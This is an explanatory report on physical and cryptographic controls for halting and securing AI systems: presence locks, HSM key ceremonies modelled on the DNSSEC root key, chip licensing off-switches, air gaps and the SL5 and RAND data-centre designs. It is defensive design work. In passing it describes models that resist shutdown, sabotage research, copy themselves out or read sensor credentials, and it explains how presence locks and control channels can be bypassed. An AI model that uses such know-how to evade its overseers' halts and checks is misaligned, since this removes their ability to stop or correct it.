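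Some products don't try to detect a person. On one family of Intel server boards, the BIOS treats the correct administrator password as the "operator presence indication". IBM's *tpm_present Command* documents a command in AIX, IBM's operating system for servers, with an option that asserts that an administrator is physically present. The command also has separate options for disabling the software and hardware signals, so an owner can turn off the software one.

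*Support for TPM Physical Presence Interface* (Berger, 2015) proposed code for SeaBIOS, open-source firmware used mainly in virtual machines. The code lets an administrator send a request from the operating system that the firmware carries out at the next restart, so nobody has to interact with the BIOS by hand. This makes sense for a virtual machine, which has no front panel, and for a company with thousands of servers. But the feature still has "physical presence" in its name, so a purchasing department could easily assume that it requires someone to be at the machine.

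A designer can check whether a lock requires physical presence by tracing the signal from the person's hand to the circuit that enforces the rule. If a management controller, a remote console or an ordinary program can produce the same signal at any point along the way, the lock is effectively a password check. The designer should also look for routes around the lock. For example, the management controller can replace a server's firmware, so the write protection has to be on the chip that stores the firmware. The controller's own firmware needs the same protection, or an intruder could take over the controller permanently.

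### Which AI settings to lock

A physical lock suits settings that staff rarely change and that would do great damage if misused. Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers, each with a write-protect switch inside the case, and a technician needs ten minutes per server. One change to all of them takes 167 hours. Two firmware updates a year would therefore take one person about two months. A daily edit to a chatbot's instructions would require 21 technicians working eight-hour shifts every day, and the last server would get the new instructions hours after the first.

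| Setting | Where to put the control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code that checks signatures, and the list of keys it accepts | Physical lock | Rarely changes, and every other check depends on it |
| Firmware of servers and management controllers | Physical lock on the part that verifies the rest | Most repairs can still go out remotely |
| Whether monitoring is on, and where its alerts go | Physical lock for switching it off or redirecting alerts | Staff rarely have a good reason to do either |
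| The monitors' detection rules | Signature and a second reviewer | Staff have to adjust them as models and attacks change |
| The rule for which weights a server accepts | Physical lock | Changes far less often than the weights |
| Routine model updates | Signature and automatic checks | Can happen many times a day during training |
| Instructions and new permissions | Signature and a second reviewer | Change often, and mistakes need quick repair |

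The lock can indirectly protect the settings that change more often. When a server starts, the locked code checks the signature on the firmware, the firmware checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the program that loads the model. That program accepts only weights and instructions with valid signatures. An engineer with a signing key can publish a new version from anywhere, but an intruder without one would first have to go to the machine and remove the check.

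This chain is strongest at start-up. Intruders who take over a running operating system may be able to skip the later checks, much as the Triton malware made the position of the key irrelevant. Restarting the server from its protected firmware restores the checks, unless the intruders have a signed version of their own software to load. For monitoring, it is better to put the switch on separate hardware that the AI system cannot reach. The sensor credentials that OpenAI's agents read in July 2026 would not have been enough to disable sensors behind such a switch.

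An intruder who obtains the signing key can change everything protected only by signatures, on every server at once, without touching a switch. A company that fits write-protect switches to 1,000 servers but keeps the signing key on an engineer's laptop has mostly protected the wrong thing. The key needs its own hardware protection, and using it should probably require approval from more than one person.

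## Holding authorisation keys in hardware security modules

A hardware security module (HSM) can keep the signing key away from intruders and enforce the approvals. It generates the private key internally and never releases it in readable form. The servers hold only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them, so an intruder gains nothing by copying it. After an emergency stop, an order to restart could go through these steps:

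1. Engineers write an order naming the racks that may restart, and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order.
2. Someone carries the order into the HSM's room on a drive.
3. The required number of card holders insert their cards, which activates the HSM.
4. The card holders compare the hash on the screen with one that the investigators read to them over the phone.
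5. The HSM signs the order, and someone carries the signature out.
6. The protected start-up code on the servers checks the signature and allows those racks to restart.

New weights or settings could follow the same process. Only their hash has to pass through the HSM, and a common type of hash is 32 bytes long, even for an 805-gigabyte model.

The fourth step is easy to skip and probably matters most. An active HSM will sign harmful orders as well as good ones, so an intruder who controls the workstation next to it could swap the file and trick the card holders into approving the wrong order. The order also needs an expiry date and a number that the servers accept only once. Otherwise an intruder could copy a genuine restart order and replay it after the next emergency stop.

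### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented key of this kind belongs to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into computers' numerical addresses. Digital signatures let resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, detect forged answers. Every chain of signatures leads back to one root key. IANA, the arm of the non-profit ICANN that runs the top of the system, manages that key and publishes its rules for doing so.

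The root key signs only other keys. Verisign uses a working key to sign the contents of the root, and IANA usually holds a ceremony four times a year to approve Verisign's working keys for the next three months. An AI operator could copy this division. A quorum would meet once a quarter to approve a working key, and engineers would then use that key from their desks to sign routine model updates. Anyone who stole the working key could also sign updates, but only until the approval expired. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) limits each approval to 21 days.

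IANA has two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each has two safes in a cage that people can enter only from the ceremony room. One safe holds the HSMs, and the other holds the smartcards that activate them, in safe-deposit boxes. A signing needs at least nine people, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022).

| Role | Number at a signing | What they control | Limit on their access |
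|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | A guard key that every deposit box needs | Cannot enter the ceremony room without a witness |
| Internal witness | 2 | Nothing, but they attest to each step | Cannot enter the ceremony room alone |
| Safe controller | 2 | The combination of one safe each | Need an escort to the safes |
| Crypto officer | 3 of the site's 7 | The second key to their own deposit box | Need an escort everywhere in the building |
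| System administrator | 1 | Codes for the door and alarm systems | Needs an escort to the safes |

The crypto officers come from separate organisations, have no ties to ICANN or Verisign, and have no contract that obliges them to attend. Between ceremonies, each officer keeps only a metal key, while the card stays in the safe. IANA publishes the cards' PIN in its policy and sets the same one on every card, so the protection comes from where the cards are kept and who is watching when somebody takes them out.

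On the day, the participants follow a script. They take the HSM and the cards out of the safes, activate the HSM and load Verisign's request from a portable drive. To check that nobody has altered the request, a Verisign representative can read out its hash over a speakerphone, or the software can check that the request follows on from the previous one. The HSM then signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the coming quarter. The officers must stay for as long as the HSM is active. Afterwards, the participants return everything to the safes in sealed, numbered bags.

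Outsiders can follow the DNSSEC root key ceremonies. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a description of the event in which everyone present checks each step and the public can watch a live stream. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists each ceremony's date and agenda, including any HSM that staff destroyed there. An AI company would have more to keep secret, but it could publish the script and the hash of each order without revealing the order's contents.

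### A jammed safe and a pandemic

During routine maintenance in El Segundo on 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, IANA's staff found that a lock on one of the safes had failed. The contents were inaccessible, but IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported that they were not at risk. Some participants had already flown in for the ceremony.

Kim Davies, who runs IANA, told the community that it had considered moving the ceremony to Virginia, where it had a complete replica of the facility (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). Under the published procedure, nobody may serve as a crypto officer at both sites, so a move would probably have meant summoning a different group of people. IANA repaired the safe instead. The work began on Friday morning, and by Saturday afternoon in California the safe was open and a new lock was being installed (Davies,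 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*). IANA rescheduled the ceremony to start 75 hours after the original time.

The delay did no harm because the ceremony was for a quarter that began on 1 April, more than six weeks later. A data centre waiting for permission to restart would have been idle for those three days. A second safe with a second HSM would have helped only if the card holders could open that one too.

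The pandemic made it harder to assemble a quorum. On 31 March 2020, Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that IANA did not have high confidence of reaching its normal quorum, because some participants had withdrawn and others could not get flights. Without new signatures, resolvers would have been unable to validate the root's signatures from July, according to Domain Incite (2020).

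The ceremony went ahead on 23 April with minimal staff, in California instead of Virginia. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that staff stood in for four community representatives, who had sent in the keys to their deposit boxes. ICANN had also considered drilling the boxes open, according to The Register (2020). The staff signed nine months' worth of approvals in one sitting. IANA had changed its policy 16 days earlier to allow this. IANA held only one more ceremony before October 2021, in February of that year.

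The arrangement kept the internet's signatures valid and still required people to be at the HSM with the cards. But the operator's staff held the independent officers' keys that day, so the officers' independence offered no useful protection against the operator. The remaining protection was publicity, including a live stream.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has since formalised this improvised process. When officers can't attend, they send their keys ahead if time permits. Otherwise, staff drill the boxes open and film themselves doing it. Once enough officers can travel again, IANA holds an extraordinary ceremony and gives them new keys.

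The quorum of outsiders therefore can't physically stop an operator that owns the building from drilling the boxes open, but it does make misuse slow and conspicuous. That may be enough for IANA, whose users would notice. An AI company that invites outside key holders to restrain its own management should expect less protection, unless the boxes are in someone else's building or the outsiders get an immediate alert when anyone opens them.

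### Replacing the root key in October 2026

On 11 October 2026, a root key generated in 2024 took over signing from the one in use since October 2018. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement four days later that the change had gone as planned. ICANN was assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key to be revoked on 11 January 2027 and removed from the root on 22 March.

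This change came about five years late. ICANN's Roy Arends explains the delay in slides for the Finnish network operators' group NOG.FI. ICANN had been preparing for a change in 2021, but the key holders could not travel in 2020 or 2021. It generated a replacement key in 2023, then abandoned it because the HSMs were reaching the end of their life. The quarterly signings continued through the pandemic because they could not be postponed, whereas replacing the key was never urgent in any particular month. AI operators should expect similar delays with any task that needs a quorum and has no deadline.

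Most resolvers accepted the new key automatically after it had been published in the root, signed by the old key, for 30 days. ICANN reported in July that more than 95% of the resolvers sending it data were ready.

Resolvers can switch to a new root key automatically only if the old key still works. If IANA permanently lost the root key, resolver operators would have to install the new one by hand, and any resolver they missed would stop working. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) assumes that staff would discover the loss no later than the next time they tried to use the key, when at least 33 days of signatures would remain. Staff would then have 48 hours to publish an interim key, and resolver operators would get at least 30 days' notice, which leaves a margin of one day.

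An equivalent loss would require an AI operator to visit every server and change the public key behind its physical lock, which would take 167 hours of work for the 1,000 servers in the earlier example. Installing two public keys from the start would avoid this. The second private key would be kept in an HSM at another site, with its own card holders, in case the first could no longer be used.

### The cards that Apple destroyed

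IANA can replace its HSMs, its officers and, eventually, its key. Apple gave up some of that freedom with the HSMs behind iCloud Keychain, which let customers who have lost all their devices recover their saved passwords. These HSMs destroy a customer's record after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. Raising the limit would require new firmware, and Apple says in its security guide that it has destroyed the administrator cards that permitted firmware changes.

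Physical presence is no longer enough to change the limit. An Apple engineer standing beside the HSM can't do it, even with a manager's approval or a court order, and nobody can bribe or threaten staff into doing it. The drawback is that Apple also can't repair a flaw in that firmware. It would presumably have to set up new HSMs and have customers' devices enrol again.

An AI operator could destroy the administrator cards to lock in a small rule that it never expects to change, such as the number of cards needed to sign a restart order. A manager would then be unable to lower the number from three to one during a crisis. Destroying the cards would be a bad idea for rules that staff have to correct as they learn, including the monitors' detection rules. The operator should test the replacement HSMs before destroying anything, because a mistake in the original set-up would be permanent.

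### Erasing the key to encrypted weights

If an operator stores a model's weights only in encrypted form and keeps the key in an HSM, deleting that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, without anyone having to find the disks. This includes backups in other countries and copies stolen without the key.

| Copy of the weights | After someone erases the key |
|---|---|
| Encrypted files and backups, including stolen ones | Useless, if no copy of the key survives |
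| Weights in the memory of running chips | Still running until someone cuts the power |
| Unencrypted checkpoints from training | Still usable |
| Copies that a thief decrypted earlier | Still usable |
| Encrypted files on a server that has kept the key in memory | Readable until that server loses power |

Erasing the key is a poor way to halt a system. An agent attacking a hospital would keep running, and the company would be unable to load the model again. Staff should cut the power first and then withhold the key by locking away the cards. This prevents new copies from starting just as well as erasure does, and staff can reverse it if the alarm was false. Erasure makes sense later, if the company has decided never to run the model again or fears that someone will force the card holders to cooperate.

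Erasing a key is also slow, because a well-kept key has backups. Under IANA's procedure, staff delete an expired key from the HSM, verify that it has gone, make new backups of the current keys if necessary and destroy the old ones, then repeat this at the other site. IANA stopped signing with the first root key in October 2018, and its list shows that staff deleted the key at one site in May 2019 and at the other in August. An AI company could move faster, but it would still need a complete record of every backup, because the key could be restored from a single forgotten smartcard.

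### Chips that need permission to keep running

Root signatures expire, which is why a missed ceremony in 2020 would have caused failures by July. Some researchers want AI chips to work in a similar way, so that people have to act to keep them running and doing nothing brings a halt. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls some simple function that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right, and goes through the same cycle:

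1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero, so the block prevents its function from working.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
3. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, such as a national regulator.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
5. The block checks the licence against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
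6. A valid licence adds a set amount to the allowance, and each operation that the block permits uses up one unit.
7. When the allowance reaches zero, the function stops until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The large number of blocks defends against people who can physically tamper with the chip's circuits. To unlock the chip, they would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the functions that the blocks control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

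Petrie's main target is a secret project with perhaps a billion dollars and more than 10,000 stolen or diverted chips. The chips may be in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection, where no "off" signal could reach them. Petrie considers direct physical control the most straightforward way to govern a data centre, and where that is possible, a breaker is much quicker than withholding a licence. If chips receive a licence once a day, an authoriser who withholds the next one will wait 12 hours on average for them to stop. At the $10 million an hour assumed earlier, the agent does $120 million of damage in that time.

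Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner but make accidental shutdowns more likely. With the one-minute signal that Nitzberg suggested, a two-minute network fault would halt all the chips. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried drives as a fallback. Facebook's 2021 outage lasted about seven hours, so a six-hour licence would have expired before engineers could restore the network needed to renew it.

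The design also makes all restarts difficult, including routine ones. Because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, a technician who opens a breaker also cancels the permission to run. That is useful after an emergency, but servers in a large data centre crash and restart often, and each restart would need a new licence. Three card holders can't assemble every time. A workable version would probably have the quorum unlock the licensing HSM for a period such as a week, during which it would issue licences automatically. The quorum would then have to meet once a week to keep the chips running, and an intruder who reached the unlocked HSM could obtain licences until the week ended.

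Petrie's paper is a design study without a working chip, and it describes several obstacles. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate. Each exchange sends about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the data centre, and an operator with an air gap might worry that a spy could hide other information in them. Outsiders would have to inspect the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys before they could trust the system. A flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. The licences apply to chips regardless of which model is running on them, and Petrie leaves licences for particular weights to future work.

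### Ho and Nvidia on hardware kill switches

The industry disagrees about whether hardware kill switches should exist. In 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, called for them because safety software is designed on the assumption that people can still shut a model down, and a devious model might interfere with that. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had argued in August that a built-in kill switch would be a dangerous single weakness, open to hackers and hostile governments.

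Ho was worried about a model that resists its operator, while Nvidia was worried about an outsider who takes over the switch. Nvidia also has a commercial reason for its view, because foreign customers are unlikely to buy chips that someone in Washington can turn off. But Nvidia's argument doesn't depend on that motive, and Petrie's design only partly answers the argument.

Thousands of blocks make it much harder to unlock a chip without permission, but they don't prevent someone from wrongly disabling it. An attacker could do that by interrupting the licences or finding one flaw that all the blocks share. Destroying every copy of the licensing key would permanently disable every chip that depends on it. Petrie proposes HSMs, several backups in different places, a quorum of independent parties and separate keys for different batches of chips. With ten batches, losing one key would still disable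 a tenth of the chips, so separate keys would reduce Nvidia's single point of failure but not remove it.

If a data centre's location and operator are known, Ho's aim can be met without the feature that Nvidia fears. Neither the model nor a foreign hacker can reach a breaker that has no network connection. If the operator also wants expiring licences, it can hold the licensing key itself, so that neither the chipmaker nor a government can switch the chips off. The expiring licences would still disable stolen chips, but they would not restrain an operator that wants to run something dangerous. Restraining such an operator requires someone else to hold a key, with all the risk that Nvidia describes.

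### When the key holders cannot meet

Illness, a storm or a jammed safe can keep a quorum from forming, and the consequences depend on what the key controls.

| What the key controls | If the holders cannot meet | If every copy of the key is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Signing new weights, settings or permissions | The system runs on as it is, and urgent repairs wait | Staff change the public key on every server |
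| Signing restart orders | Running systems continue, and halted ones stay off | The same |
| Decrypting stored weights | Running copies continue, but nobody can replace one that fails | The stored model is lost |
| Licensing chips to continue | Everything stops when the allowance runs out | The chips are permanently useless |

Under any of these arrangements, staff should be able to halt the system without the quorum. The holders' absence then causes expense and inconvenience but doesn't leave a dangerous system running, unless a repair they must authorise was meant to remove the danger. In that case staff can halt the system until the holders arrive.

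Signing approvals in advance covers some absences, as it did for IANA in 2020. When a quorum approves this month's weights and settings, it can also approve last month's, so that engineers can go back to them without another meeting. Advance restart orders are riskier, because whoever has one can restart the system before anyone has investigated the shutdown. IANA keeps its surplus signatures in secure storage and releases them only as their dates approach, but nobody can predict when a restart will be needed.

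IANA commits to accommodating a ceremony only with 30 days' notice, which is acceptable for a key it uses four times a year. But holders who authorise restarts need to live near the HSM and share an on-call rota, which rules out most of the independent experts a company might want. One compromise is for local staff to sign restart orders and for outside experts to sign only changes to the list of authorised signers.

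## Isolating the control network and admitting people to the machines

Orders to stop, restart or change an AI system reach its servers over a network, unless somebody carries them in by hand. Cutting that network off from the outside prevents an intruder abroad from sending orders, but it also prevents the operator's own engineer from sending them from home. That engineer may be the first to notice that an agent is attacking a hospital.

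An operator can isolate the whole system, including the AI, or only the network that carries commands to it. A public chatbot has to exchange messages with its users, but the management controllers on its machines do not need to communicate with those users.

### Management networks, diodes and air gaps

The mildest form of isolation is a separate management network, which keeps the servers' management controllers off the cables that carry users' traffic. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), lists known weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked credentials and insecure interfaces that give an intruder full remote access. A separate network therefore adds little protection if staff can log in to it from home, because an intruder can try the same route.

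A data diode is hardware that lets data through in only one direction. In a typical optical version, the sending side has a light source but no detector, and the receiving side has a detector but no light source, so no change of settings can reverse the flow. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance for industrial plants from Britain's cyber security agency and partners in six other countries, cautions that a diode guarantees only the direction of flow. Malicious data can still pass through in the permitted direction.

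An air gap removes the connection altogether.

| Control network | Can remote staff see the system? | Can they halt it? | What a remote intruder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management network that staff can reach from outside | Yes | Yes | Anything staff can do |
| Diode pointing outwards | Yes | Only by phoning someone on site | Read the outgoing data |
| Diode pointing inwards | No | Yes, if the site accepts a stop command | Send commands without seeing the result |
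| Air gap | No | Only by phoning someone on site | Nothing, without help from a person or a tampered device |

An outward diode is a good default, because staff elsewhere can watch the system and phone a technician. NCSC suggests that a site under attack could cut its other links and keep a diode running for logs and measurements. For critical security controls, the guidance suggests that it may be appropriate to allow administration only by local physical access.

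Isolating the AI as well makes a fast halt less urgent, since an agent behind an air gap can't attack a hospital. In the earlier halt example, requiring physical presence became worthwhile once an hour's delay cost less than $450,000, and an air gap might bring the cost below that. A real air gap would also have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet in July. But an isolated agent could still sabotage research, take over other machines inside the gap, or tamper with files that staff later carry out.

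### A line that carries only a stop signal

An operator who wants isolated controls and a remote halt could add a line that does nothing except stop the racks:

1. Someone in a control room elsewhere turns a key, and a transmitter sends a coded series of light pulses down a dedicated fibre.
2. Inside the data centre, a receiver with no transmitter of its own compares the pulses with a stored code.
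3. If they match, the receiver operates a relay that trips the breakers on both power paths to the racks.
4. The breakers stay open until someone at the racks resets them by hand.
5. A separate diode pointing outwards sends the racks' power readings to the control room, because the stop line itself can't confirm anything.

The receiver should be a simple circuit connected only to the relay. An intruder who took complete control of it could stop the racks or block a remote stop, but could not start the racks, change a setting or read any data.

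The NCSC considers a pair of data diodes, one in each direction, bad design if software on the protected side has to process untrusted data and coordinate the two flows. The stop line avoids this problem because no incoming data reaches the servers. That would change if somebody later used the same fibre to send restart orders or settings.

The stop line mainly puts the site's availability at risk. Anyone who learns the code or gets into the control room can shut the racks down, and can do it again after each reset. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether technicians are already on site. In the earlier figures, staff need an urgent halt twice a year, and waiting an extra 48 minutes for an on-call technician costs $8 million each time. The stop line would save that $16 million a year, so if a wrongful halt costs $5 million, the line would be worthwhile unless it caused more than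 about three extra wrongful halts a year. With technicians on site day and night, it would save only three minutes per urgent halt, or $1 million a year, which one extra wrongful halt every five years would cancel out.

The designer must also decide what happens when the line breaks. If the racks stop only when pulses arrive, someone who cuts the fibre disables the remote stop, perhaps without anyone noticing until the next test. If the racks stop when a constant signal ends, a digger that accidentally cuts the cable halts the site. The constant signal is probably better for internal tests, while pulses with frequent checks are probably better for a service that hospitals depend on. Either way, the fibre should not share equipment with the main or management network, since those two networks failed together in Facebook's 2021 outage.

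A cheaper alternative follows NCSC's advice that all connections should start from inside the protected network. A server could check an outside computer once a minute for a stop command. This leaves no open port for an intruder to try, but software still has to interpret the reply, and an agent that controlled the server could ignore it.

### The air gap in the SL5 draft

Security Level 5, or SL5, is the top level of a scale that RAND published in 2024 for protecting model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an AI developer would have to build to reach it. The standard is meant to defend against state operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The preliminary draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

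Under the draft, a developer would train its most sensitive models and use them internally on a network with no outside connections. The network can cover several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. This kind of air gap requires people to be in an approved room, but that room may be far from the machine. An engineer in the San Francisco office could therefore presumably halt a job in a data centre in another state, and an intruder who reached any approved room might be able to use the same route.

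The controls are stricter around the weights, which stay in "Weight Enclaves". These are isolated parts of the network that each occupy a single building. Only code that staff have tested and signed may run there, and the draft bans interactive coding, so an engineer can't type in a change. Experiments that AI models devise run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges. The AI chips must reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an intruder controls their server.

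Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft doesn't set an exact limit, but at about 0.2 megabits a second, the 805 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights from the earlier example would take a year to leak out. That rate is roughly 4,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a team of researchers but far too little for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

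The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, but it makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft mentions daily exchanges by drive as a speculative possibility and lists training across sites among its open questions.

Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI, which might sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines, as a kind of insider. They state that this revision "does not include mitigations specific to misaligned AI", although future revisions probably will. They expect defences against states to address many of the same risks. That seems right for theft, since the limit on outgoing data slows a spy and a model equally. It is less convincing for shutdown, because the draft has no rule about who may halt a model, how quickly, or whether the switch must be out of the model's reach. Because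 the draft only supplements NIST's catalogue of controls, a developer would have to take its emergency shutoff requirements from PE-10, with all the gaps described earlier.

Even the full set of defences may hold a very capable system only for a while. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment can give people time to find better solutions.

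### Entering a Red Zone

All hardware on the SL5 network must be in a "Red Zone", a room that follows US construction rules for handling classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and the draft allows windows only where safety codes demand them. Every entrance has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, sensors that detect a second person slipping through, and a login that requires more than one proof of identity.

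The draft grades staff on five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone at the highest level must continuously escort everyone else, including staff one level below and suppliers' technicians, and the site must log everything the people under escort do.

These rules make it harder to reach a switch quickly. Keeping a pair on site day and night takes about ten people, all with the highest clearance. If the pair is on call instead, the halt has to wait for the person who lives farther away. The draft adopts response times of 5 or 15 minutes for intrusion alarms, depending on how the site stores its sensitive material, but sets none for reaching a power switch.

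A stop button outside the Red Zone would solve much of this, provided its wiring didn't break the room's shielding. A guard with no clearance could then halt the racks in seconds, while a reset would still require two cleared people to go inside. The draft also requires dual authorisation, meaning that two people must approve a command, but each developer chooses which commands this covers and can exempt halts. In its notes on that control, NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring dual authorisation when safety demands an immediate response.

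### RAND's sealed data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more restrictive building for models that have finished training. The design would divide the system into strictly separated parts connected through diodes. It would verify the most critical components with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that they behave as specified. It would also keep the software fixed and restrict physical access. RAND accepts that these limits make the design unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

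Steve Comer of RAND had presented similar choices in March. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) treat the data centre as a factory and remove every step and feature it can do without. Their decisions include no networking, fixed software, restricted physical inputs, minimal staff on site, and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions.

With fixed software, nearly every reconfiguration requires someone to be present. If that software included the system's instructions, an unauthorised edit like the one to Grok's would be very difficult, but repairs also have to wait for a visit. Keeping few staff on site reduces the number of potential insiders but may leave nobody near the switch when something goes wrong. A service that tolerates interruptions can make up for this with automatic halts and a constant-signal stop line, since a wrongful halt does it little harm.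 An emergency service would need a fallback in case of such a halt.

A data centre that answers questions needs data to flow both ways, and NCSC is wary of using diodes for two-way traffic. At a minimum, it expects hardware to check the structure of untrusted data before any software reads it. RAND's design relies on formally verified protocols between the separated parts, which should greatly reduce the risk of an attacker taking over the software with a malformed message. The protocols can't establish that a well-formed question is harmless, so an attacker could still try to manipulate the model with ordinary text.

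### NIST's draft and hourly repairs

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, and the staff to a separate initiative, so it offers little guidance on doors or escorts. It recommends that a person give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into service, but that person need not be on site. It also classes autonomous AI agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

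It finds that hardware in these data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, which is a problem for presence controls. Suppose a site has 12,500 servers, one fails every hour, and each repair takes half an hour. Technicians who repair each one immediately will spend 12 hours a day among the racks, and anyone who wants to tamper with the equipment will have a good excuse to be there.

Saving up the repairs for one visit a week is a smaller burden by comparison. Up to 168 servers would be out of service, or 1.3% of the total, and half that on average. This works only if the software can keep running when a server fails. Guo and Tomlinson recommend such software anyway, because a single failure can otherwise halt a training run that lasts for weeks.

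### Drafts, finished documents and adoption

None of these designs is yet a requirement for AI companies. NIST took comments on its draft until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the document is voluntary for private companies, though a final version could be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. RAND's report is finished, but it describes a strategy and recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps.

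The SL5 draft lists OpenAI's security chiefs and Anthropic's deputy security chief among its contributors, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. It does not name any site that meets the standard. The draft is meant to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a research training programme where members of the draft's team are mentors, the next version and implementation guidance are in progress.

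*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page on the project, says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and will probably still do so when AI can automate AI research. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts them at roughly level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. Both are outside estimates, since the companies don't publish their levels.

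According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, a finished specification from the European standards body ETSI prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, which can change anything on a server. How much this limits remote control will depend on the details. On many servers, an engineer can log in remotely to an ordinary account and then raise its privileges. A site would have to block that route as well as remote consoles that run through the management controller.

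### Colocation, contractors and remote hands

Most companies have nothing like a Red Zone. Many rent space in a colocation site, a building whose owner provides power, cooling and guards while each customer installs its own servers. The customer's engineers may be hundreds of miles away, so they ask the site's technicians to press buttons and swap parts, a service called "remote hands".

This service can defeat a presence requirement. A technician who releases a stop button because of a request in a support ticket is physically present, but the decision came over a network. An intruder with the customer's password could have written the ticket, so the lock is no more secure than the password.

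Remote hands are an advantage for halting, though. A site with technicians on duty at night can give a small company roughly the 35-minute response in the earlier time budget without five extra salaries. The customer and the site should agree in advance on what technicians may do after a phone call. This could include cutting power to a named rack, because a mistake is expensive but reversible. Before releasing a stop or opening a firmware lock, the technician should call back a number from a paper list and speak to someone with the authority to approve it.

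Contractors who work remotely are also a risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. NCSC gives the example of a supplier that connects remotely to maintain one machine and can reach all the others because the network isn't divided. It recommends switching on remote access only when someone needs it. It also advises checking whether contracts allow a switch from remote support to site visits, since suppliers may otherwise have no obligation to come on site when an operator isolates its network in an emergency.

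Security staff have become more worried about people with physical access to the machines. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measures concern, and the number of incidents may not have risen with it.

### What entry logs, cameras and escorts prove

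Someone investigating a suspicious change will usually have several records of who was near the machine, each with its own blind spot.

| Record | What it might show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Badge log | Someone used this badge at this door at 3:10 | Who carried the badge, and who followed them in |
| Vestibule log | One person entered and passed two identity checks | What that person did inside |
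| Camera | A visitor stood at rack 14 and plugged in a drive | What was on the drive |
| Escort's notes | The visitor replaced a network card | Whether the card was genuine |
| Server log | The firmware changed at 3:14 | Who changed it, and whether someone has edited the log |

The records are much more useful together. If the firmware changed at 3:14 and the door records show that the room was empty, somebody got past a lock that was supposed to require presence. A site can run this comparison automatically and page staff when the records disagree. It should store the records where neither a visitor nor the AI can alter them, such as on a computer in another building that receives them through an outward diode.

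Cameras can leak information. Thiergart and colleagues ban them from Red Zones, along with microphones and video-conferencing equipment. If a site extended this ban to security cameras, it would depend on the second person in the room to report what happened, so that person would need to understand the work.

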